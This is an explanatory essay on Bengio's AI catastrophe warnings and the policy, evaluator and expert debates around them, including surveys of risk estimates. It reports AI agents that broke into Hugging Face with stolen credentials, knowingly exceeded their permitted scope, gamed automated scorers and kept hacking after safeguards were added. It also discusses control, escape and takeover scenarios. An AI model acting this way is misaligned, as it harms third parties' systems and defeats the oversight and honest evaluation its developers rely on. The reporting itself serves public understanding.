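- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to bring out such behaviour do not count.

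The Hugging Face incident injured nobody, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if the fourth case applied, which is open to dispute. The code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act also covers serious cybersecurity breaches and calls for a first report within five days. OpenAI, a Californian company, could therefore have to report the same event in Europe but not in California.

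Bengio has more support for this demand than for any other. Altman told the Council that the world needs fast and accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents. Amodei proposed notifying other countries of incidents that affect global security. Delangue suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their agents did.

On the day they spoke, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). With a shared system, governments would not have to rely on press conferences to learn of such incidents.

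Companies could reasonably object that a public report might show attackers which flaws to use, or that it would invite lawsuits. Computer security researchers usually address this by reporting a flaw privately and publishing it after it is fixed. Delangue's proposal needs more care, since full records could contain stolen passwords and personal data. Strict duties could also discourage companies from looking for problems, so a law would have to punish concealment much more heavily than promptly reported mistakes.

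### Independence from the companies

Bengio told the Council that the first thing needed was "true scientific independence from the companies". Anthropic has begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk assessors, including company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in certain categories, such as customer data and details of model design. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

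In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and can publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

This is much more access than outsiders had before the summer, although Anthropic still redacted much of the key evidence in METR's October study.

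Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company can't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to give up the audit.

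METR's lack of authority is the hardest of these problems to excuse, because it would remain even if METR had enough staff and no friends in the industry. METR can only publish its findings, while a bank supervisor has government powers. Legislators could change this by letting a regulator choose the evaluators and pay them from a levy on developers. The social ties would be harder to remove, since few people outside this small field know how to evaluate a frontier model.

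#### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. On 9 October OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". Forlini (2026) writes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that they had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation.

OpenAI says an internal investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports the company's statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers reject that account. Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him it fired him for the way he had done it. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details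 from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the researchers for putting safety above its near-term interests.

OpenAI has not said exactly what the three did wrong, so outsiders can't tell which side is right. A company may have good reason to punish careless handling of secrets, even by people who work on safety. But the researchers also fear that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals have discouraged other staff from disagreeing openly, which could happen whichever side is right.

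California's law protects some employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. It doesn't mention private evaluators like METR. If governments want to rely on such evaluators, they could extend the protection to staff who answer the evaluators' questions.

### Would rivals simply overtake?

National rules bind only the developers within a country's reach. In the example of a review before training, an American company that normally improved by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index would slow to about 9. It would lose a five-point lead over a Chinese rival that kept its old pace in about 13 months. This risk of losing a lead is the best argument against strict rules in only one country. It is a much weaker argument against requiring incident reports or insurance, which need not delay training.

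Bengio wants an international agreement. He told AFP in September that AI is "an international challenge, a bit like nuclear weapons". In February he told Transformer that such an agreement is in every country's rational interest. "You want the other guy to follow some rules, and vice versa," he said, citing the management of nuclear risks as a precedent.

The comparison with nuclear arms control works well for motives. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other but signed treaties because each feared an unlimited arms race more than it disliked the limits. Countries competing over AI could have a similar motive, since a system that escaped control could harm the country that built it as well as that country's enemies. But nuclear treaties slowed the spread of the weapons without stopping it, and the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals expired in February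 2026.

Verification is much harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. A nuclear bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which are scarce, radioactive and difficult to make. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency measure these materials and try to detect the loss of as little as eight kilograms of plutonium. A thief can copy an AI model onto a few disks and leave the original in place. A data centre training a dangerous model can look much like one training a harmless model, and ordinary businesses want both the chips and the models.

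Inspectors could count the chips instead. A treaty might, for example, ban any training run of more than 10²⁷ operations. A chip that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and works at 40% of its capacity does about 3.5 × 10²¹ in 100 days, so a developer would need roughly 290,000 such chips to reach the limit in that time. A site of that size uses so much electricity that it would be hard to hide. But if better methods made each operation three times as useful every year, about 32,000 chips could produce the same model two years later. The treaty would have to keep lowering its limit to prevent that.

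Counting chips does not show how they are being used. A developer could keep records of each training run and let inspectors repeat randomly chosen parts of it. If the developer had falsified 5% of the record, inspectors who checked 60 parts would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. This would work only for computers the country had declared, so inspectors would still need to find secret sites. They would also need to see valuable code, or use equipment that could check the code without revealing it.

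### The Security Council debate

Some of the companies' leaders support a limited version of this. Amodei proposed to the Council that countries start with narrow agreements that all can accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked for systems to let states verify each other's commitments, and for common tests for loss of control and misuse. Reuters reported that Altman told the Council that labs in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone.

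France chaired the meeting, which the Center on International Cooperation describes as the Council's first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France argued that the Council should be involved because AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

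The United States refused, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He had given his reasons in New Delhi in February, arguing that AI can't lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control" (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)). His objection has some force against a single world regulator, which could be slow and would hold a lot of power. It applies less to Amodei's narrow agreements, which two governments could negotiate and check without a world regulator.

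In Berlin, Bengio proposed a coalition of countries that would guide AI for the public benefit. The EU could be an important member, because companies that want European customers have to follow its rules. A coalition without the United States and China could keep dangerous products out of its own markets, but it could not stop companies from training them in those two countries.

### What the United States and China have agreed

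The two governments have moved a little closer in direct talks. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Center on International Cooperation calls this a "narrow" deal. Like the crisis hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, it could help in an emergency, but unlike an arms treaty, it doesn't limit what either side builds. For example, if an escaped AI agent attacked a Chinese bank, a quick American explanation could keep Beijing from treating the attack as an act of war.

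Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China said in its own account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Neither phrase commits a government to a particular test, limit or inspection.

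US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

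## Do other experts agree?

The governments that would have to negotiate such agreements get very different advice about how large the danger is. Even the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, disagree. Hinton puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 10–20%, while LeCun says he isn't worried about it at all. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists well-known figures' estimates of the chance of catastrophe, which range from less than 0.01% (LeCun) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). Some of them meant extinction and others meant a permanent loss of human power, but that difference can't explain such a wide range.

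Many people first heard of this dispute in September 2026, when researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), an online panic followed as millions learned that AI researchers routinely calculate the odds of extinction.

### Geoffrey Hinton

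Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk freely about the risks of AI. On the BBC's Newsnight on 9 September, he said that a 10% chance of extinction did not seem unreasonable, although nobody knows how to estimate it properly. He also called it silly to say 1%, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026). These remarks don't fit together well, because if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to rule out 1%. He used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now thinks it may be ten years or less.

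Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, objected that such forecasts are irresponsible and unscientific (CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026)). Nvidia would lose sales if AI development slowed, but Huang is right that no study produced Hinton's number. Hinton more or less conceded this in an October interview with the Guardian, which 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) summarised. He said he wasn't predicting anything and only wanted people to see that something extremely serious could happen. He said nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over. Few people would get in at 1% either, so his case for caution doesn't depend on the exact figure.

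Hinton's main argument is about subgoals, the steps an AI works out for itself to reach a goal that people gave it. He says a moderately intelligent AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere might decide to get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that people wanted a better world to live in. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports that Hinton also fears a benevolent superintelligence might take control simply to "get stuff done".

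The July attack supports part of this. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face as a step towards passing a test, and nobody had told them to. Hinton also cites the attack as a case of agents conspiring to deceive researchers, but the outside investigators found that the agents were nearly always trying to fool an automated scorer.

Hinton and Bengio differ most on what to build. Hinton thinks people might be safer with an AI whose "main concern is our well-being", while Bengio wants a predictor with no concerns of its own. Hinton's approach would require developers to instil the right goal and check that the AI had learned it, and Bengio thinks current training can't do that. Bengio's approach avoids this problem at first, but the problem partly returns when he turns his predictor into an agent.

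Hinton and Bengio also describe regulation differently. Both want independent experts to test models, and both cite the approval of medicines as an example. But Hinton says regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes, while Bengio's demand for proof of safety before training would sometimes slow or stop AI development.

### Daniel Kokotajlo

CBS Sunday Morning interviewed Hinton on 27 September for a segment on AI that teaches itself to become smarter (CBS News' *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?* (2026)). The segment also featured Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. He and four co-authors wrote *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI agents take over AI research and progress becomes too fast for people to check the work. Each generation of AI helps to train the next, so a misaligned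 one can pass on its own aims instead of its developers'. AI wipes out humanity in one ending, while in the other the developers slow down in time but a small group ends up with enormous power.

Kokotajlo extrapolates from trends in AI research and cites evidence that AI deceives people. "We're catching our AIs lying," he said in a 2025 interview that the British magazine Prospect quoted. Events in 2026 have supported the first steps of his scenario, since AI now does a growing share of the leading companies' research and has deceived people in tests. But those events don't yet show that AI progress can sustain itself.

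The title *AI 2027* also suggests more certainty than Kokotajlo has. In January 2026 he gave a 10% chance that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would arrive by 2027, and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2195. Bengio recommended the scenario when it came out, though he added that "nobody has a crystal ball". Kokotajlo bases his warning on a particular sequence of events much more than Bengio does, and Bengio's case for precaution would still hold if that sequence turned out to be wrong.

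### Is Bengio too hopeful?

Some people who share Bengio's alarm have much less faith in a technical solution. Yampolskiy compares controlling a superintelligence to building a "perpetual safety machine", which he thinks is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. A system that is smarter than people and runs indefinitely would have to avoid a fatal mistake forever. If the chance of a fatal mistake in any year is ε, the chance of getting through n years is

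(1 − ε)ⁿ

Even a small risk of catastrophe would eventually lead to one if it stayed constant. At a risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 90% over a century but only 37% over a thousand years.

This calculation assumes that the yearly risk never falls. If it started at 0.1% and halved every ten years, the total risk over all future time would be about 2%. People might achieve such a decline if safe AI helped them make later AI safer, which is roughly what Bengio hopes for. Yampolskiy's argument is a good reason to doubt any promise of permanent safety, but it doesn't show that Bengio's project is hopeless.

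Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei and others, said in September that he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Bengio expects his safe agents to take years, so if Christiano is right, they could come too late even if the design works.

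Such worries lead some researchers to conclude that only a halt would be enough. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that avoiding extinction would require coordination among "all relevant companies and governments". It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and ban research towards superintelligence. Bengio also wants a treaty. But he expects safe and powerful AI to be possible fairly soon, whereas this proposal would stop the most advanced work until developers could do it safely.

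The objection to this is mostly political. The proposal acknowledges that governments don't yet have the will to agree to a halt, and a plan that needs every major power to agree may be even less likely to succeed in time than one that needs good engineering. But the two plans are compatible, and a halt would give LawZero the time Bengio says it lacks.

### Yann LeCun

LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist and now runs his own company, AMI Labs. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he has "zero concerns" about the 2026 incidents. He blames bad engineering and calls the incidents "totally preventable". He says the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" and the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed".

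At an event in Seoul on 12 October, Yann LeCun said that AI taking over the world is science fiction because today's systems aren't smart enough, according to a Korean news report (박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He said they mostly reproduce what people already know, except in mathematics and software, and understand the physical world poorly. He expects AI to improve gradually in many fields, which would rule out the sudden arrival of an all-powerful system, and he thinks that with proper standards AI development is safer than building jet aircraft.

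The incidents support his complaint about engineering. OpenAI resumed its tests in July even though it had seen agents misuse a shared service. But the transcripts contradict his claim that the agents did exactly what they were asked. Their instructions allowed one specified flaw, and some agents wrote that they were going beyond it.

The phrase "totally preventable" is also less reassuring than it sounds. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed further hacks by its agents, and Ma notes that some happened after the company had added safeguards in response to the July attack. OpenAI had every reason to prevent another escape and still failed. LeCun's comparison with jets supports Bengio, since aircraft are safe partly because of the kind of strict outside checks Bengio wants for AI.

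LeCun's two exceptions, mathematics and software, are also a problem for his argument. An AI that is original in those fields could find new ways to break into computers and speed up AI research, even if it understood very little about the physical world. LeCun's doubts are much more persuasive about the last stage of Bengio's scenario, in which AI no longer needs people to run factories and power stations.

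### Andrew Ng

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning research team, Google Brain, has doubted warnings like Bengio's for more than a decade. CBS Sunday Morning consulted him on whether people should take the warnings seriously. In 2015 he compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He has since argued that nobody has described a plausible way for AI to cause extinction, and that AI is more likely to help humanity survive other threats, such as pandemics.

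Ng once tested a scenario much like Hinton's carbon dioxide example. In December 2023, he wrote in his newsletter, The Batch, that he had given GPT-4 a pretend command that would start a nuclear war. He then told the model to reduce carbon dioxide levels, adding that people cause most of the emissions. He tried many versions of the prompt, but GPT-4 never used the command. It chose options such as a publicity campaign about climate change instead.

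Ng's test showed that a language model can understand what people mean by a request, contrary to an assumption behind some older warnings about AI. One of the agents at Hugging Face showed similar restraint when it chose not to delete the company's machines. But GPT-4 was answering a few prompts, while the agents of 2026 worked for days and had gone through far more reinforcement learning. Many of them understood the rules and broke them anyway. Ng's experiment is therefore much better evidence that an AI can understand its instructions than that it will follow them when breaking them earns more reward.

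### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a more detailed alternative to Bengio's view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can control, and that it is a mistake to treat it as a separate species. They don't mean that it is unimportant, since they put electricity and the internet in the same category. They expect AI's effects to arrive slowly, because businesses and institutions take years to reorganise around a new technology.

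In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit several mistakes. They say they paid too little attention to what could go wrong during testing, before a company releases a model, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also say they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a particular field, such as hacking, while remaining poor at others.

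They still reject the idea that an agent is catastrophic just because it has escaped. They would rather identify each way an agent could do serious harm and defend against it. Hacking now worries them most, because an agent can do it without human help. They also think developers would do more good by spending extra money on "control" than on alignment. Control means restricting and watching an agent so that it can't do much harm even if it is misaligned. They say known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, and they are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace with AI if companies and governments invest enough.

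They say the incidents also support their "continuity hypothesis", the idea that warning signs appear well before disaster. The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did, and society reacted fiercely to fairly small harms. This is a good point, because if every generation of AI misbehaves visibly before the next one becomes more dangerous, people get many chances to respond.

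The weakness is that people know only about the agents they have caught. An agent that hid its activity well would not appear in the evidence, so the known cases will always make agents look clumsy. Volunteers were still finding traces of agents on obscure websites months after the activity began. Warnings also help only if companies act on them, and OpenAI had missed several before July.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, disputes an earlier step in the argument, that slow effects show AI is normal. It argues that AI could spread gradually through the economy and still be unlike any previous technology. But it reaches a very different conclusion from Bengio's, that because AI is so unusual, the United States and its allies must keep control of where it goes and must not slow down their defences. People can therefore agree with Bengio about how unusual AI is and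 still want to race.

Kapoor and Narayanan's proposals are closer to Bengio's than their description of AI as "normal technology" suggests. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they call for urgent action on control. But they would keep improving the restraints on today's agents, while Bengio thinks that a sufficiently capable agent will eventually get past them.

### Are the warnings a form of marketing?

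A company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, and may welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. In 2023, Ng accused large technology companies of spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with free, open models.

The accusation came up again in 2026. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, suspect that company leaders may have self-serving reasons for wanting to slow down, but warn that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, goes further, arguing that journalists and researchers uncritically accepted the industry's story about powerful agents. He says the agents in July were following a logical path that OpenAI had failed to block, not cheating or hacking.

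Bengio told the Security Council that he understood why people suspected "a marketing stunt", but that independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour. This is a strong reply in the case of the July attack. Hugging Face found the break-in and reported it to law enforcement before anyone knew that OpenAI was involved. The agents used stolen credentials and exploited software flaws. That is hacking by any ordinary definition, whether or not OpenAI should have stopped them.

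OpenAI's conduct doesn't look much like a publicity campaign either. It kept quiet about the German wiki until outsiders exposed the episode. LeCun, who has no sympathy for the warnings, calls them "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Coxon says many executives are more frightened in private than they sound in the press.

The charge is stronger against forecasts than against reports of incidents. Outsiders can check whether agents broke into a company, but they can't check an executive's statement that the next model will be ten times as dangerous. A company's motives matter more when its word is the main evidence. The charge applies less to Bengio and Hinton, who don't sell frontier models, although Bengio's nonprofit depends on donors and governments that share his concern.

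President Trump dismissed the warnings more bluntly on 14 September, calling them "hoaxes", RTL Today reported. This was a political position rather than an expert assessment. His own government had already asked companies to limit access to some of their models.

### Do the warnings distract from present harms?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, thinks AI poses many real risks, but not extinction by 2030. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, argues that a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has worsened the harms AI already causes. He was responding to Coxon's television appearance, though he also defended Coxon against personal attacks and thought the resignation post was useful for understanding what people inside the companies believe.

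The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings like Bengio's make people care less about present harms from AI, such as fraud, discrimination or lost jobs. In experiments published in 2025, they showed headlines to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read about AI catastrophe, and others read about AI's present harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Every group was more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

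Those experiments measured public worry, but legislators have limited time and have to bargain. A better example for Marcus is the June draft bill in the House of Representatives, which would combine audits of four frontier developers with a suspension of state AI laws. A law that covers only the largest models also doesn't help someone unfairly rejected by a small company's hiring software.

However, many of Bengio's proposals would help with both kinds of harm. Incident reports and liability insurance would be useful after a deleted database as well as after a disaster. The conflict is much sharper over where to spend money and political effort than over what to put in the law.

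### What do surveys of experts find?

Prominent people may hold unusual views, so surveys give a better picture of opinion in the field. The most relevant recent one is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks the same group for forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. Narayanan is a co-author, so the project isn't the work of worried people alone. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts replied, including 63 computer scientists and 97 people who worked at policy think tanks.

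The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's answers to questions about catastrophe, collected between 19 May and 10 June 2026, just before the July attack. An event counts as a catastrophe if it kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, which today would mean more than 800 million people. The experts answered separately for slow progress, in which AI is just a capable assistant, and for rapid progress, in which AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

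| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Much of the disagreement about danger may therefore be a disagreement about speed. As a rough illustration, somebody who accepted these figures and thought rapid progress had a 25% chance would put the risk by 2100 at

0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%

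If the chance of rapid progress were 75%, the risk would be 8%. Even so, Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance of extinction within a few decades is well above the median expert's estimate for a less severe disaster.

The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters, who were unusually accurate in past forecasting contests, said 70%, and the general public said 35%.

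A study by two groups at MIT sounds more alarming, but it defines a catastrophe broadly, as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A severe computer outage could therefore qualify on cost alone. The researchers questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds in late 2025, letting them see each other's reasoning and revise their answers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030.

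The two groups of experts also seem to disagree about how soon such losses will come. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%. The risks overlap, so the implied chance is lower. The other panel's median answers imply only about a 16% chance of a disaster by 2031, even though 50 deaths would be enough to count. Asking about 24 separate dangers probably produces higher estimates than asking about one event.

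The largest survey of AI researchers is from 2023 and is now mainly of historical interest. It drew 2,778 replies, from about 15% of the people invited. For one question, 1,321 researchers estimated the chance of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median answer as 5% and the mean as 16.2%. The mean was much higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

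### What can such surveys show?

Surveys show what a group of people believes, and the results depend heavily on which group is asked. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard adapted the 2023 question for their audience, the mean answer was 50.5%. In February 2026, 59 people who were due to attend a summit on existential risk estimated the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Their median was 25%, half of them answered between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. People who already think a danger is serious are more likely to work on it, so a high figure is to be expected from this group.

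*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety were the least worried. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate goals. The survey doesn't show whether learning the arguments makes people worry or whether people who already worry go and learn the arguments.

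Estimates of the risk also depend on how the question is worded. In one forecasting study, the public's median estimate of existential risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the researchers changed how they asked. Experts' estimates may shift less, but people generally find it very hard to distinguish between tiny probabilities.

Agreement does not prove much either. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the 2023 question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The median estimate was 10%, and nine in ten estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human experts. The models were trained on much of the same text, including Hinton's interviews and the earlier surveys, so their answers are closer to one opinion than to 241 independent ones.

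Researchers can't check forecasts of human extinction against past cases, but they can check shorter-term forecasts, such as the panel's estimate of a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. A good record on such questions would be a reason to trust a forecaster somewhat more on the larger ones, though the same skill may not carry over to an unprecedented event.

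More evidence may not bring the two sides together quickly. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute arranged long debates between sceptics and people worried about AI. The groups started about 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and neither moved much. They also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the most informative was a finding by evaluators such as METR that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but they expected this to close the gap by only about one point.
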